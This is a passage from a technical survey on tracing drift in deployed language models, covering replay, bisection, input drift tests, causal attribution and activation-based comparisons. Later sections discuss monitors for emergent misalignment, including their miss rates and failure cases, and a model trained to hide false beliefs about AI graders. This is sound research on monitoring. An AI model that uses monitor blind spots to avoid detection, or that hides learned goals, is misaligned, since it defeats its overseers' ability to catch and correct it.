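In a *shadow run*, the system sends a copy of each live request to a second version, records the result and discards the answer without showing it to users. Both versions process identical requests, so the comparison is more precise than one between two similar groups, but every copied request has to be processed twice. Teams usually shadow a candidate for release. To trace drift, the support assistant's engineers could instead keep January's system running on a small sample of each month's traffic. In June, the same probe would give 0.230 for January's system and 0.275 for the live one. The rise from 0.200 to 0.230 comes from the change in requests, and the remaining gap of 0.045 is the combined effect of the new weights and pipeline on the requests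 people now send.

### Searching the version history

Once replay points to the weights or the pipeline, the engineers have to find the version responsible. They can use *bisection*, which repeatedly halves the range of versions to search. They start by testing the version in the middle of the history. If it gives the old reading, the change came later, and if it gives the new one, the change came at that version or earlier. The version-control program Git automates this search for code and can look for a change in any property, not only a bug. In an example from its manual, searching 675 remaining revisions takes roughly ten more steps. A model that its developer replaces every five hours, as Cursor can do, would go through about 725 versions between January and June, and ten tests would also be enough to search those.

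The tests should use June's requests, on which the new weights have an effect of 0.040 instead of 0.020. They also need to be precise, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the remaining versions. If each test has a 5% chance of error, ten tests have a 40% chance of at least one. If a version that no longer runs is next to the one that introduced the change, Git can only narrow the cause to those two.

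Bisection also assumes that a single version caused the drift. If eight fine-tunes each raised the score by 0.005, the search would stop at whichever one pushed the total past the engineers' threshold, even though it contributed no more than the other seven. When drift is slow, it is therefore wise to replay a dozen versions spread across the history before starting. Bisection is justified if the score makes a single jump between two of them, but pointless if it climbs steadily.

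### TRACE

A more theoretical method needs no crossed table. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, study what happens to a model's performance on its original data after retraining on different data, as when a hospital's image classifier is updated with pictures from another hospital's scanners. They measure performance by *risk*, the average loss over a population, where loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. The quantity to explain is

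ΔR = R_old(new model) − R_old(old model),

with both risks taken on the old population. Its size can be no larger than the sum of four terms:

- the old model's *generalization gap*, the difference between its risk on its training sample and on the population behind that sample;
- the same gap for the new model on the new data;
- the difference between the old model's risk on the old sample and the new model's risk on the new sample;
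- the *covariate-shift penalty*, the difference between the new model's risk on the new population and on the old one.

The third term mixes two causes, so Anjidani and colleagues split it again, into the effect of giving the old model the new sample and the effect of then switching models. They estimate the effect of switching from the average distance between the two models' outputs on the same inputs. They estimate the effects of the data by multiplying the distance between the old and new inputs by the model's sensitivity, which is how fast its loss can change as an input changes.

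The method assumes that covariate shift is the only change in the data, and that the loss has an upper limit and limited sensitivity. In theory, the sensitivity is the steepest slope anywhere, but the researchers use the 99th percentile of measured slopes. This may be lower than the steepest slope, so the computed total is an estimate of scale and not a guaranteed bound.

The mathematical example supporting it has a flaw. For a simple linear model, the paper says that the true change in risk grows in proportion to the data shift, as the bound does. But by its own formula, the difference between the models' weights grows with the *square* of a small shift, and so does the resulting change in risk. Halving a small shift therefore cuts the true change to about a quarter, but the main term of the bound only to a half.

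In experiments, the total rose and fell with the true change. On two artificial datasets, the rank correlations were 0.98 and about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match in order. But the total was much larger than the true change. In the most severe case on the second dataset, the risk changed by 0.33 while the total was 21.5, with 12.0 from the model switch and 9.5 from the data shift. This doesn't mean the switch caused 56% of the harm, because the terms are worst-case allowances that add up to 65 times the harm.

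Two tests used DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches. In one, the researchers compared two ways of choosing paintings for retraining and blamed a rising model-switch term for one method's poor results on photographs. But in their table, that method changed the risk on photographs less than its rival did in all five rounds. The other test ranked 20 retrained models by expected harm, with a rank correlation of 0.94, and at one threshold it separated harmful updates from harmless ones perfectly. But the data distance was almost the same for all 20 models, so the ranking in effect depended only on the model-switch term. This supports using output distance as a warning sign before release, when fresh labels are scarce, but it does not test whether TRACE can separate the effects of data from those of the model. Engineers who have stored inputs with correct answers can run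 both models on them and measure ΔR directly.

### When replay fails

Replay depends on having the old parts. Suppose January's weights are lost but the requests, the pipeline and the reading of 0.200 survive. The engineers can run June's weights on January's requests, which gives 0.220, and then switch to June's requests, which gives 0.270. This attributes 0.020 to the weights and 0.050 to the requests, but only for the order in which the weights change first. The engineers can't run January's weights on June's requests, so they can't detect the interaction or calculate Shapley values.

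Replay is harder when an agent uses live tools. A web search today returns different results from one in January, and an agent that issues refunds would issue them again during replay. Shah recommends recording every input that could vary, including tool results, but does not cover real tools with side effects. If a new version makes a call that the old one never made, the recording has no result to return.

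Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the missing tool results, in a test on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the coding agent Codex. A third model tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to guessing, once the simulator had the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. Simulated results can look real to a model and still differ from what the tools would have returned, but replays of an unchanged model also gave misbehaviour rates similar to those in the real records.

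The last difficulty is that the model affects what its users write. Suppose a fine-tune makes the support assistant warmer, and people respond by writing about more personal and alarming matters. June's stored requests contain those messages, so a crossed replay counts their effect under D, although the change in W caused them. Better records cannot fix this, because nobody knows what the same people would have written to January's model. The engineers would have to randomly assign users to the old and new versions for several weeks and compare what the two groups write.

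## How is a change in the input data detected and traced to its source?

When the support assistant's engineers ran June's requests through January's weights and pipeline, the score rose from 0.200 to 0.230. They can't tell from this increase what is new about the requests, or whether customers wrote them that way. If the company stores requests only after preprocessing, a fault that cuts off the start of long messages is already in the stored copies, and in the replay it will look like new customer behaviour. The engineers therefore have to compare June's inputs with January's directly.

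### What teams measure

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 academic and industry publications and lists the measures each uses to detect data drift. The table shows five of these measures and the number of publications listed for each.

| Measure | How it compares two periods | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Largest gap between the two cumulative distributions | 19 |
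| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities | 12 |
| Population stability index (the review writes "probability stability index") | Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, added together | 9 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Each distribution against the average of the two | 7 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Similarity of whole records within and between periods | 1 |

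The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the main measure in a software library for health data that Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) describe in *dashi*. If pᵢ is the share of old inputs in category i, qᵢ the share of new ones and mᵢ the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose the engineers sort the assistant's messages by length.

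| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| June | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Average | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The January sum is 0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.375) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.125) = 0.039 and the June sum is 0.052, so the divergence, which is their average, is 0.046. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is simpler to calculate. In January 80% of messages were short or medium and in June 95% were, so the statistic is at least 0.15.

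The amount of data strongly affects whether a gap sets off an alarm. At the 5% level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags gaps above about 0.06 with 1,000 messages from each month, and above about 0.002 with a million. A service with a million messages a month would therefore get an alarm when about 0.2% of them changed category. Naveed and colleagues list this excessive sensitivity at scale as an unsolved problem in their 2026 review of production monitoring.

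Tests on one feature at a time can also miss a change in how features combine. For example, long messages might come from business customers in January and from private customers in June, while the totals for length and customer type stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy can detect this. A neural network first turns each message into a vector, called an *embedding*, so that similar messages have nearby vectors. The statistic is the average similarity of pairs within January, plus the average within June, minus twice the average between the months. The engineers then shuffle the month labels many times and recompute the statistic to see how large it gets by chance.

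The 2026 review found that teams use both scheduled and real-time checks for traditional models. Real-time checks were more common for generative AI, partly because operators also use them to block unacceptable answers. Feature drift is among the properties teams monitor most, but only two of the 94 sources describe monitoring concept drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 report no formal evaluation and nine report a test in live production. The most common difficulty, mentioned in 31 sources, is finding the root cause.

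An input drift alarm is also a poor indicator of harm to the model's performance. Leest and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe the correlation between drift metrics and lost performance as weak. They write that a failed join blanking a whole group of columns may hardly matter, while a short delay in one other feature can do serious damage. Input drift is just as weakly linked to internal readings. A large change in message length might not change a linear probe's mean score, because the score depends on only one direction of the activations.

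### Prevalence shift or covariate shift?

Roschewitz and colleagues tried to use these tests to identify the type of change as well as detect it. Their method takes a batch of new medical images without diagnoses and classifies the change as a different disease rate (prevalence shift), some other difference in the images (covariate shift), or both.

1. Compare the diagnostic model's output probabilities with those for a reference set, using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. Compare embeddings of the images as well, using maximum mean discrepancy.
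2. If either comparison finds a difference, estimate the new disease rate from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the reference images to have that disease rate, and compare the embeddings again. If the difference has disappeared, call it a prevalence shift.
4. If the difference remains, there is a covariate shift. Compare the outputs again too. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, the disease rate has changed as well.

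The researchers tested this on two collections of chest X-rays (RSNA Pneumonia and PadChest), one of mammograms (EMBED) and one of retinal photographs that they assembled from three public datasets. They created the shifts by resampling, for example to raise the share of women or of images from one scanner, and ran each test 200 times.

| Shift | New images | Correctly identified, on average |
|---|---|---|
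| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or site | 500 (250 exams for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence and covariate together | 1,000 | 85% |

The average for combined shifts ranges from 75% for changes in sex and disease rate in PadChest to 100% on the retinal photographs. One likely reason is that step 2 relies on the model's outputs, which a covariate shift can distort.

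The experiments also show why a single test isn't enough. Output comparisons caught fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women in the X-ray data, because those changes hardly affect a pneumonia score. Embedding comparisons caught fewer than half of the prevalence shifts. The diagnostic model's own embeddings were poor at revealing changes in the share of women, whereas embeddings from a network trained without labels on everyday photographs did well. A separate network also helps with attribution, provided that nobody updates it, because a change in the monitored model's weights would change that model's embeddings of identical inputs and look like a change in the inputs.

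Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify the source of a covariate shift. It gives the same result, covariate shift, for a population change, such as more women among the patients, and for a materialization change, such as a new scanner that alters how the hospital records the same patients.

### Two causes of the same shift

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by Leest and colleagues, is about this ambiguity. Its example of a music-streaming service whose recorded listening falls is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose the service has 100 subscribers. In January, 80 are active, and 5% of them will cancel. The other 20 are inactive, and 50% of them will cancel, so the service should expect 4 + 10 = 14 cancellations. In June, the data show only 40 active subscribers.

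| What happened | True cancellations | Estimate by importance weighting | Estimate by optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people stopped listening | 32 | 32 | 14 |
| A failed join set 40 active people's listening to zero | 14 | 32 | 14 |

Importance weighting here counts each inactive subscriber from January three times and each active subscriber half a time. It assumes that people with zero recorded activity cancel as often as before, which is false if many of them are still listening. *Optimal transport* pairs each new record with an old one so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, then copies the old record's outcome. It therefore assumes that only the records changed, not the people. The recorded activity is identical in both rows of the table, so the engineers could not choose between the methods by testing it.

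The researchers also tested optimal transport and a mixture of both changes in the experiment with real subscriber data described earlier for importance weighting. They simulated the change in behaviour by drawing more of the less active users. They averaged the errors over 30 draws.

| Error in estimated F1 | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
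| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each correction works when its assumption holds but otherwise makes the estimate worse. When both changes happened together, the engineers would have done better to keep the old estimate.

### Reproducing a fault on old data

Leest and colleagues' remedy uses information other than the feature values. Data pipelines can record whether a join succeeded, how old a stored table was and which version of the code ran. Engineers compare these records between the two periods, then recreate any differences they find in old data for which they know the correct answers.

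Suppose that 60% of new records lack the customer's age and the live pipeline fills the gap with 33. The engineers replace the age with 33 in 60% of the old records. They then reweight the old records to match the new population, using only variables that the fault didn't affect, such as country and activity. They run the model on these records and score its predictions against the known answers to estimate current performance. If they repeat the test with the original ages, the difference between the two scores estimates how much fixing the fault would improve performance.

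The researchers wrote such procedures for six kinds of fault: missing fields, failed joins, stale tables, delayed event streams, changed mappings and partly released code updates. They injected these faults into twelve benchmark tasks and three datasets with dates, covering subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. The table gives the errors for missing fields and failed joins.

| Error in estimated F1 | Twelve benchmark tasks | Subscriptions | Loans |
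|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 0.048 | 0.112 | 0.029 |
| Importance weighting | 0.040 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Optimal transport | 0.122 | 0.157 | 0.042 |
| Recreate fault and reweight | 0.026 | 0.068 | 0.034 |

The combined method had the smallest error in most comparisons. On the loan data, it gave the best estimate of accuracy, but assuming no change gave a better estimate of F1. An error of 0.068 on the subscription data is still large for a team that wants to detect a drop of a few points.

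The estimates of repair gain may be more useful in practice. In a twelve-week simulation with five faults, repairing faults in order of alarm size would have been a poor strategy. In week 6, the subscriber profile join failed for a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have gained little. Repairing a changed payment mapping would have gained more. In week 9, correcting a mix-up of currency units would have helped most by far, yet the gain measured on the old population was slightly below zero. In week 12, restoring an outdated activity table would have *lowered* the F1-score.

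The method also missed a sharp loss of performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. None of the injected faults caused this loss, and the researchers didn't establish what did. They made every fault themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method a list of the ones that had occurred. In a harder test with four faults at once, the method beat importance weighting in every comparison where its input identified at least one of them, but nobody has tested it when engineers identify the wrong fault.

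The support assistant's engineers could truncate January's long messages as the faulty preprocessing step does and measure how much the score changes. Estimating the population change would take more care. Leest and colleagues allow engineers to use the records that a fault left intact, provided that the kind of person or request a record describes had no bearing on whether it was affected. Truncation affects only long messages, so the intact messages are not a fair sample of June's customers. The engineers would have to rely on variables that truncation doesn't alter, such as the type of customer or the product concerned.

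### Attribution over a causal graph

Once the engineers have ruled out a recording fault, they may still want to know which part of the population change matters. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that starts from a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a *mechanism*, which is its probability distribution given its direct causes. The method replaces old mechanisms with new ones, one at a time, and records how much the quantity of interest changes. Because the result depends on the order of replacement, the method averages over all orders with the Shapley value, as in the replay of requests, weights and pipeline.

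Suppose the type of customer writing to the support assistant affects what a message contains, and the message determines the probe score. The engineers keep the weights and pipeline at their January versions.

| | Share of private customers | Mean score, business | Mean score, private | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.200 |
| June | 50% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.230 |

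With June's customer mix and January's messages for each type, the mean would be 0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.24 = 0.215. With January's mix and June's messages, it would be 0.8 · 0.20 + 0.2 · 0.26 = 0.212. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be applied, the customer mix accounts for 0.0165 of the rise and the messages for 0.0135.

These shares are less precise than they look. If each monthly mean has a standard error of 0.010 and scores vary equally for both types of customer, the 0.0135 has a standard error of about 0.015 and could easily be noise. Budhathoki and colleagues warn that even when a mechanism hasn't changed, estimates of it from two samples will differ, and the method will then attribute a share to it. They recommend first testing whether each variable depends on the period, given its direct causes. If it doesn't, the analyst can set its share to zero and estimate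 its mechanism from both periods together.

In simulations where the true shares were known, the method was accurate when the researchers fitted the mechanisms with the right kind of equation. With 500 observations and changes of between 1 and 5 in each altered mechanism, the errors across all variables added up to 0.29 on average. A more flexible type of model was less accurate, and its errors grew with the size of the change. The only real application compared men with women, rather than one period with another, using US census data from 1994. Differences in occupation between men and women with the same education accounted for nearly all of the gap in the measure of income.

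Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to a model's performance. They reweight old records to imitate a world in which only one mechanism has changed, since they can't observe one. In one case study, they trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from the South. The Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the patients' ages. The researchers had removed older patients from the Midwestern data beforehand, so they knew that age mattered. When they added older patients to the training data, the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This confirms that the method found a real cause, but not that the 29.5% figure is correct.

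### Routing an alarm with ML System Maps

Part of the problem for a company is deciding who should investigate. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest et al.) proposes drawing causal graphs at several levels of detail, called ML System Maps, and working through them when an alarm goes off. The paper's example is a company that predicts which customers will leave, decides whom to contact and ranks the promotions to send them. A shift in those rankings could set off an alarm.

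The engineers begin with a coarse map with one node for each subsystem's output. If they trace the change to the decision about whom to contact, the promotion model may simply be getting data about different customers because the retention team changed its policy. If they trace it to the activity features, they open a detailed map of the data pipeline and look for a faulty component, such as a parser that drops events or a table that is out of date. If they trace it to the raw data entering the pipeline, they turn to a map of the outside world. For example, a service outage might explain why customers were less active.

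The procedure can also end in "cannot determine" when activity has changed but none of its known causes has. The reason might be an undiscovered internal fault or an outside event that isn't on the map. Allowing this result is sensible, because an attribution method whose shares must add up to the total will always attribute the change to something. However, the paper is a proposal and research agenda, and it does not evaluate whether the maps lead engineers to the right component or how much work it takes to keep them current.

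### Known graphs, labels and overlap

All causal attribution depends on the causal arrows being right. Zhang and colleagues show this with a model that predicts y as a multiple of x. If the multiple is one half and the average of the cause rises from 0 to 2, the model's mean squared error rises by exactly 1 whether x causes y or y causes x, given the same amount of random noise in the effect. The whole increase is attributed to x in the first case and to y in the second. In general, the direction of an arrow can't be learned from observed data alone. Engineers know the arrows inside software they built but know much less about why customers write what they write, and a wrong arrow there changes the attribution without warning.

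Explaining a change in performance also requires *labels*, the correct answers for past inputs. Zhang and colleagues' method requires labels from both periods. Leest and colleagues' method for reproducing faults requires only old labels, but it then depends on the assumption that people who look the same on the unaffected variables still behave the same. When the researchers added new labels, the method's estimates of repair gain in F1 and accuracy improved, and they improved more when the two populations differed more. In the streaming simulation, labels arrived after 37 days. Internal statistics don't require labels. A probe score is available for every request as soon as the model has processed it, so the engineers can divide the score's rise among causes without knowing whether any of the answers were right.

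Reweighting also requires *overlap*, meaning that the old data must include the kinds of records found in the new data, because reweighting can only change how heavily old records count. If the support assistant began accepting images in March, no weighting of January's requests will include one. Thin overlap is harder to notice. Suppose complaints about a new product made up 1% of 2,000 sampled requests in January and 20% in June. Each of the 20 old complaints must then count 20 times, and by the usual formula for effective sample size, the 2,000 requests carry only as much information as about 430 equally weighted ones. Leest and colleagues limited every weight to 5, which keeps a few records from dominating the estimate. Here, that limit would bring the complaints to only about 6% of the weighted sample instead of 20%, so the result would miss most of the population change.

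## What do activations and weights reveal about retraining or fine-tuning?

The crossed replay showed that new weights caused part of the rise in the support assistant's score. Engineers who have both sets of weights can also examine what the retraining changed inside the model. The first and easiest check is whether the weights changed at all.

### Weight hashes

A *cryptographic hash* turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 format. The same file always gives the same string, and two different files practically never share one. If the weight files from January and June have the same hash, the stored weights are identical, and the engineers can rule out retraining without running the model. But they must hash every file that contributes weights. Many fine-tunes come as an *adapter*, a small separate file of extra weights that the server adds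 to the main ones, so the main file's hash stays the same. Some servers also round the weights to fewer bits while loading them, which doesn't change the main file's hash either.

A changed hash is much less informative. Altering one weight out of billions gives a completely different string, so the hash doesn't indicate the size of the change. The hash can also change when the model's behaviour does not, for example if someone saves the same numbers in another file format. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which a developer reorders the hidden units in a layer and rearranges the matrices on either side to match, so the weights differ but the model computes the same function.

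### Activations on a fixed probe set

To find out what a change did, the engineers can run both versions on the same fixed probe set, with the same pipeline, and subtract the average activations:

δ = x̄(new) − x̄(old).

The length of δ is the size of the change, and its direction can give a clue to what the change was about. Measuring δ is worthwhile even if the answers look the same, because Kaplan found that an internal change may not show in them. A linear probe's mean score changes only by w · δ, where w is the probe's weight vector, so the score can reflect a small part of the change. For example, if w has length 0.02, δ has length 4 and the score changes by 0.020, the cosine of the angle between w and δ is 0.020 / (0.02 × 4) = 0.25. The component of δ along w then accounts for only 0.25², or about 6%, of the squared length of δ.

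Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Delta Activations* that the direction of δ depends on the training subject. They fine-tuned three base models on law, maths, medicine, common sense and coding, making three versions per subject from separate examples. They then measured δ on five prompts with almost no content, such as an instruction to "provide a response". Versions trained on the same subject had similar δ. The silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.61. Comparing the adapters' weights directly gave a score of −0.04, which means no useful grouping.

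Engineers could divide a drift between two fine-tunes if the δ from both together were the sum of their separate shifts. Xu and colleagues found weak evidence that it is. For a model trained on maths and coding together, δ had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the sum of the two separate shifts, only slightly higher than its 0.70 with the maths shift alone.

### Persona vectors and trait-space monitoring

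Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 to track changes in a model's character. For a trait such as "evil", they use opposing system prompts to obtain answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. If activations shift along this vector towards the trait during fine-tuning, that suggests the model is acquiring it.

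*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to seven traits at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. The aim is to detect *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The method has five steps.

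1. For each trait, write five system prompts that express it and five that oppose it. For harmlessness, one prompt tells the model to refuse harmful requests, and an opposing one tells it to disregard safety and ethics.
2. Combine every system prompt with the same 30 questions, such as "Is it ever okay to lie?" Record the original model's activations at the last input token in one chosen layer. This gives 150 activation vectors for each side of the trait.
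3. Subtract the average of the opposing side, h̄⁻, from the average of the expressing side, h̄⁺, and scale the result to length 1. The trait direction is d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖.
4. At each checkpoint k during fine-tuning, run 115 neutral prompts without the trait instructions and average the activations to get h̄(k). The prompts range from technical and ethical questions to small talk, and none mentions the traits.
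5. Calculate the drift along each trait t as Δₜ = (h̄(k) − h̄(0)) · dₜ / ‖h̄(0)‖, where h̄(0) is the average before fine-tuning.

The seven values of Δₜ form the normalised drift vector. Dividing by ‖h̄(0)‖ makes drift comparable across models, since the typical length of their activations varies by a factor of about 80.

In the main experiments, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with adapters, on 1,000 examples at a time. They used four training sets for calibration: insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths problems, and a mostly benign mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. For each model, they trained a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven drift values. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers and called a checkpoint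 dangerous if more than 6% were misaligned.

They then tested the monitors on three unseen training sets: number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. Training on these sets produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
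| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Total size of weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The results depended on both the choice of directions and the prediction method. The method missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven traits unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. A linear model using the original safety traits missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

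The sparse autoencoder's poor result may be due more to the alarm threshold than to the features. With a different prediction method, its features ranked checkpoints by danger almost as well as the traits did (0.975 against 0.989, where 1 is a perfect ranking), but that version still missed 41.9% at the 6% threshold.

As in Kaplan's experiments, a change along these traits does not by itself show that training was harmful. Across the calibration runs, a single axis, mainly towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift. Harmless maths training moved Llama and Gemma in nearly the same direction as bad medical advice did, but less far. In a more controlled test, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on the same questions about extreme sports with either dangerous or sensible answers. The sensible answers moved Llama 72% as far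 as the dangerous ones, even though at most 0.46% of any model's answers were misaligned after sensible training. The monitors still distinguished the two kinds of training, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 0.9% of safe ones.

The method is less useful as an early warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised its alarm at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test in 16, earlier in four and later in four. The monitor also needs recalibrating when the set-up changes. Monitors calibrated on adapters missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. On a larger Qwen model, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibrating on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. For models that were misaligned at the start, even recalibration did not produce a reliable monitor.

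The support assistant's engineers would therefore have to make trial fine-tunes of their model, including harmful ones, before they could trust such a monitor. Even then, the monitor would only predict whether the model had become misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that it does not identify the cause.

### Comparing whole representations

A few chosen directions can miss a change in the rest of the activation space. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares all the activations in a layer at once. Let X and Y contain the old and new activations, with one row for each input in the fixed probe set and one column for each activation. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

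CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the inputs have the same arrangement relative to one another in both versions, and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. With only one activation, CKA is just the squared correlation between its old and new values.

CKA does not detect some changes that matter for drift. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, it could raise every probe score by 0.020, but CKA would remain exactly 1 because it subtracts the column means. CKA also stays at 1 if all the activations rotate together, although a rotation can ruin a probe. CKA should therefore supplement rather than replace the mean difference δ.

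*Procrustes distance* rotates one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Another approach is to list the distances between every pair of inputs in each version of the model and check whether the two lists rank the pairs in the same order. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) uses this approach and defines drift as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation between the lists. Raju developed this measure, called Shesha, so the comparisons with CKA and Procrustes are not independent tests.

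Raju compared 23 pairs of models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters, nearly all of them a base model and the version tuned to follow instructions. The average drift was 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA (measured as 1 − CKA). The two scales have no common unit, so these figures don't support Raju's conclusion that Shesha is nearly twice as sensitive. Part of the measured drift may also come from the pipeline rather than the weights. Raju applied a chat template, which adds formatting around a prompt, to every model that had one. Base models often have none, so the two models in some pairs probably received different text.

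The early-warning test has a similar weakness. Raju added random noise in small steps to 26 models that turn sentences into vectors, and set the alarm threshold at 5% for every measure. Shesha crossed it before CKA in 19 models and at the same step in the other seven. But a measure that gives larger numbers will reach a common threshold sooner. Raju also tested the measures on small artificial changes to the weights, comparing them across all possible thresholds. They detected lost accuracy almost equally well, with scores of 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA.

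Raju also measured the drift caused by *quantization*, storing the weights in fewer bits. The main text reports a drift of 0.74% for 8-bit weights and 3.6% for 4-bit weights, but an appendix table gives 2.1% and 6.2% for what appears to be the same experiment. By either set of figures, quantization changed the representations much less than instruction tuning did.

### Which features move

Similarity scores don't show what a change is about. Chopra (2026) tried to find this out in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* by running Gemma 3 1B's activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same public sparse autoencoder, which was trained on the original model. The table shows cosine similarities between the values before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means no change in direction.

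| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Maths | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

At a cosine similarity of 0.960, the difference between two vectors of equal length is √(2 × 0.04) = 0.28 times as long as either. That is a larger change than Chopra suggests by describing the activations as largely undisturbed. The features changed much more, especially in the later layer, though some of this may come from the old dictionary fitting the new weights poorly.

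To see which features changed, Chopra found the main directions of activation change and selected those that disturbed unusually many features. An AI judge then sorted the ten most disturbed features for each selected direction by subject. In layer 22, features related to code were the largest group after training on maths (25%) and on logical inference (40%), although neither task involved programming. In layer 7, half of the features disturbed by maths training concerned unrelated trivia. The samples are tiny (the 40% is four features out of ten), but they suggest that a feature's label is not a reliable guide to the training data. If a code feature became more active in the support assistant, that would not show that the developer had trained the model on code.

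Chopra also concludes that safety training acts mainly on early layers, because it disturbed 30 features in layer 7 and only 10 in layer 22. But the method counts ten features for every direction it selects, so these figures show only that it selected three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The similarities in the table suggest that safety training changed features more in layer 22, as the other tasks did.

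### Recovering the subject of fine-tuning

If a fine-tune is narrow enough, its subject can show up in the model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They then inserted this average into the activations for a simple prompt and recorded which words the model predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "options". Adding the difference to the activations as the model generated text also pushed its answers towards the training subject.

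The researchers gave these results to an AI agent that could also ask the old and new models five questions. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation results identified it for 39%.

Ordinary product updates are harder to interpret. Broad training for chat left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent could no longer reliably identify what the narrow data was about.

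In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared outputs instead of activations. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, they found the 100 tokens whose raw scores had risen most, then counted how often each token appeared on these lists. This revealed more relevant words than the activation method did, even when the training data was diluted with two parts unrelated text to one part narrow text.

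They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, and then to hide them. The method found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. One was "chocolate", from the belief that graders prefer recipes containing it. Words for colours, related to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

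Comparing weights avoids this dependence on the choice of text, at least when searching for a change. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract each old weight matrix from the new one and break the difference into simple parts, using the *singular value decomposition*:

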